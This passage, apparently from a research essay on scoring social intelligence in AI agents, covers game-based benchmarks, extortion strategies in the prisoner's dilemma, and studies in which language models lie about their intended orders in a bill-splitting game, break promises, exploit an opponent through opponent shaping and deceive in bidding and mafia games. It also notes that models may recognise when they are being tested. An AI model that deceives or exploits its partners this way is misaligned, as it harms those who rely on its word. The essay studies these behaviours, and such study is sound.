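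The study applied the scales to 15 models and 63 tasks. Models trained to reason step by step did better than standard ones on both social inference and logic, which suggests that social scores partly follow general ones. But 15 models are too few to establish how 18 abilities vary together. The tasks also came from existing question-and-answer benchmarks, so the social scale measures what a model can infer about others when no other agents are responding to it.

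This difference matters because a model can predict what others will do without making good use of the prediction. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Matthew Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but struggled to adapt their play, even when the partner followed a very simple policy. The language models in Singh's prisoner's dilemma tournaments did adapt, within a few rounds, when an opponent changed strategy. Still, a high score on questions about other minds is weak evidence that a model will perform well among other agents.

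Scores from actual games aren't clear evidence of a separate social ability either. The following correlations compare how the eight models that played all three games in Game Arena ranked in each game, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Pair of games | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chess and Werewolf | 0.62 |
| Poker and Werewolf | 0.21 |
| Chess and poker | 0.02 |

A model's rank in chess predicted its rank in Werewolf better than its rank in poker did. A shared social ability should make the poker and Werewolf rankings similar, because both games reward bluffing and reading other players. With only eight models, the difference could be due to chance, and several of the models came from the same developers, which may have given them similar strengths.

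## Does earning more reward make an agent socially intelligent?

Under the 2014 definition, earning more reward does make an agent socially intelligent, and a sociable agent that earns little does not qualify. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's reason is that a measurement should follow directly from the definition, not from traits such as generosity or extroversion.

This is a good reason to score what happens in play, but it doesn't settle whose rewards to count. A tester could define social intelligence as the average reward of an agent's co-agents and calculate it just as directly from the same matches. The case for using the agent's own reward rests on Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Someone who starts from Thorndike's phrase about acting "wisely in human relations" could reasonably want social intelligence to include more than that ability.

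### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

If only an agent's own reward counts, it may score well by exploiting others. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can dictate how the two players' average scores relate, whatever the other does. They use the same points as Axelrod: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both blame, and 5 against 0 if only one blames. One of their strategies enforces the following relation over a long game:

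extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (other player's average − 1).

The extortioner earns three times as much above the 1 point for mutual blame as the other player does. It only has to remember the previous round to do this.

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
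| Both blamed | 0 |

If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. The extortioner then averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 3.73, and the other player averages 7/11 × 3 = 1.91. The cooperator's score is poor, but it would get only 1 by always blaming. A player that keeps adjusting its behaviour to score more therefore tends to end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against a greedier extortioner, with a factor of 5 instead of 3. In every run they tried, the extortioner ended up with its maximum of 3.94 and the learner with 1.59.

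Extortion works much less well against co-agents that don't learn. An agent that always blames earns 5 points per round against an unconditional cooperator, more than any extortioner can. Against Tit for Tat or a copy of itself, an extortioner ends up in permanent mutual blame and averages 1 point per round.

### Co-agents that push back

Press and Dyson point out that a player with a theory of mind has another option. If it realises that the extortioner might change its strategy, it can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, and hold out for better terms.

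In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. The extortionate programs earned €0.19 to €0.21 per round, more than their human opponents. But generous programs, which are designed never to finish ahead of the other player, earned about €0.24. The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2% with the extortionate ones.

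The best reply to the objection about exploitation is that the social intelligence score counts points, not matches won, so the generous programs score higher even though they lose to their partners. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly finds that extortion does very well head to head but poorly in large, evolving populations, where generous strategies replace it.

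A tester can also add co-agents that make extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu (*Outlearning extortioners*, 2023) call such strategies "unbending" and show that some generous strategies are unbending. Suppose a generous co-agent ensures that its average score falls short of 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation, by twice as much as the other player's does. Solving its equation together with the extortioner's gives these averages.

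| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Co-agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

The co-agent suffers more than the extortioner, but an extortioner that wants points does best by demanding only an equal share.

The reply fails when co-agents don't resist. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. Partners might also stop resisting when extortioners can earn a bonus for being competitive, as human extortioners could in experiments that Chen and Fu describe.

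Learning programs can be easier to exploit than people. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), some trained agents have discovered extortion by themselves. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small language model against each other. One copy updated its policy after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", updated only after a series of five games, so its training rewarded moves that changed what its opponent learned. The shaper ended up with 3.96 points per round and its opponent with 0.10, a wider gap than extortion could produce.

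Under the 2014 definition, the shaper is highly socially intelligent among learners of this kind. This is defensible, since a successful swindler has to influence other people, and a measure of ability should count that skill. But it means that a high score is not evidence that an agent is good for others to interact with.

### Averages, worst cases and regret

An average can also hide an agent's failure with partners it seldom meets. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models share a restaurant bill over ten rounds. Each model orders a cheap dish, which is worth 5 and costs 2, or an expensive one, which is worth 10 and costs 8, and they split the bill equally. Each model gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Whatever the others order, a model gets 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish than the cheap one.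 Before ordering, the models take turns announcing what they will order, but they are free to order something else.

The table shows how one Llama 4 Maverick did with three kinds of companions. The third column is what it would have earned by always ordering the expensive option, with its companions' orders unchanged. Regret is that amount minus what it actually earned.

| Four companions | Llama's average | Best available | Regret | Companions' average |
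|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.99 | 6.75 | 3.76 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.62 |

The GPT and Claude models ordered expensive regardless of what the Llama announced, while the Llama tended to believe them when they announced cheap. Judging by the payoffs, the Llama ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds with the GPT models and 52% with the Claude models.

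With equal weights on the three groups, the Llama averages 1.28. Its average rises to 2.73 if Llamas make up 90% of the companions and the other two groups 5% each, but its worst-case score, the lowest result with any group, is 0.02 under either weighting. The Llama does best with other Llamas, yet its regret is also largest with them because it passed up the chance to exploit them. A regret score based on an agent's own reward therefore penalizes an agent for choosing not to exploit its companions.

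The best defense of the definition is that a tester who cares about rare partners can give them more weight. This works if the tester knows beforehand which partners matter. A worst-case score needs a different formula, because the worst partner may differ from one agent to the next and fixed weights cannot account for that. Scoring agents by regret, the gap between the best available result and the agent's own, can change the ranking only if the tester uses the largest regret instead of the average. The best available result is the same for every agent in a given slot with given co-agents, so average regret equals a constant minus the original score and produces the same ranking.

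Worst-case scores have a weakness too, because a single co-agent that no agent can do well against can determine them. In the prisoner's dilemma, no agent averages more than 1 against a co-agent that always blames, so including one can leave good agents with the same worst-case score. Using the largest regret avoids this, because regret compares an agent's reward with the best it could have earned against the same co-agent.

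None of these scores penalizes an agent for harming its partners. The Claude models earned 2.62 with the Llama model at the table, compared with the 2.00 they would get if everyone ordered the expensive option. Because they did well with the most vulnerable companion, a worst-case score over their own rewards would miss the harm to it.

### Counting what the others get

A tester needs to measure both the group's average payoff and the gap between its members' payoffs. The average alone doesn't reveal exploitation. Across all five diners, it is 2.06 with one Llama among GPT models and 2.10 with one among Claude models, slightly above the 2.00 for five GPT models, even though the Llama is exploited in both groups. The gap between the Llama and its companions does reveal the exploitation, at 1.55 with GPT and 2.60 with Claude. But the gap alone doesn't show how well the group does, because it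 is 0 for both five GPT models and five Llamas, although the Llamas earn 50% more.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies broken promises by their effects on both the individual and the group. The researchers gave nine language models a promise to keep or break in various single-round games, and the models broke it in 56.6% of cases. The table shows how often the models took each kind of opportunity to break a promise when one existed.

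| Kind of broken promise | Effect on own payoff | Effect on the group | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gain | None or gain | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gain | Loss | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | None or loss | Gain | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | None or loss | None or loss | 19.3% |

The models were more willing to break a promise for their own benefit when the group didn't suffer. However, the researchers had assigned the promises, and a model may treat its own promises differently.

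Adding up payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. Smith and colleagues avoid this assumption in the protocol for the Concordia contest by scoring an agent on the share of players who follow jointly cooperative strategies. This scoring method requires situations where the designers already know what counts as cooperating.

The tester could instead build welfare into the rewards and leave the 2014 formula alone. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried this with their shaper in two ways. When they made mutual cooperation its most rewarding outcome, both models learned to cooperate, and the opponent's average rose to 2.86. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the game's equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. Rewarding both players with that sum would prevent this, but it would also remove the conflict of interest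 that makes the prisoner's dilemma a useful test. To learn how an agent handles that conflict, it is better to leave the rewards unchanged and report welfare and fairness beside the score.

### What the agent would pursue by itself

A score shows how well an agent pursues the goals the tester set, and no choice of rewards or weights can reveal which goals it would pursue otherwise. In the restaurant game, every model had instructions to maximise its own outcome, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were following instructions when they announced a cheap order and then placed an expensive one. The same caution applies to *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which found that language models playing the mafia, whose role is to deceive, were harder to detect than human players in a game of hidden roles.

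Deception doesn't reliably raise the score either. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that language models bidding for work deceived by default, and that explicit permission to deceive led them to fabricate more without winning more often. In the restaurant, groups of five GPT models and groups of five Llamas both almost never ordered what they had announced. The GPT models ended up with 2.00 each, while the Llamas, which announced expensive orders but placed cheap ones, got 2.99.

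*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes cooperative capabilities from cooperative dispositions. An agent may be able to find a deal that benefits everyone but prefer to see the other side lose, or it may want such a deal but be unable to find one. The best defence of the 2014 definition is that it is meant to measure only capabilities. But people who work with an agent will also want to know its disposition.

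Disposition calls for a different kind of measure, according to Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a paper that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote. More of a capability never hurts, whereas an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity, their word for a systematic tendency. They model the chance of success on a task as

A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

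Here θ is the strength of the agent's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets its steepness, and A scales the result so that the chance is 1 in the middle of the range. The chance is about 1/2 at either limit. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes a standard model of capability.

In one of their examples, an agent prefers red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the agent can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. In experiments on four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

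*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) applies the idea to cooperation. In some of its test items, an agent can go wrong either by refusing to coordinate or by taking on its partner's failures. The Llama's behaviour in the restaurant is consistent with this. Its willingness to order cheaply suited a table of Llamas but was far too strong for a table of Claude models.

Such measures need dispositions stable enough to measure. When Huynh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own payoff mattered, its contributions at zero risk fell almost to nothing. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) expects later models to have more persistent dispositions, partly because developers will want agents that behave consistently. It also warns that models may notice when they are being tested, and calls for evidence on when their reasoning about cooperation in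 simplified tests predicts their behavior in realistic settings.
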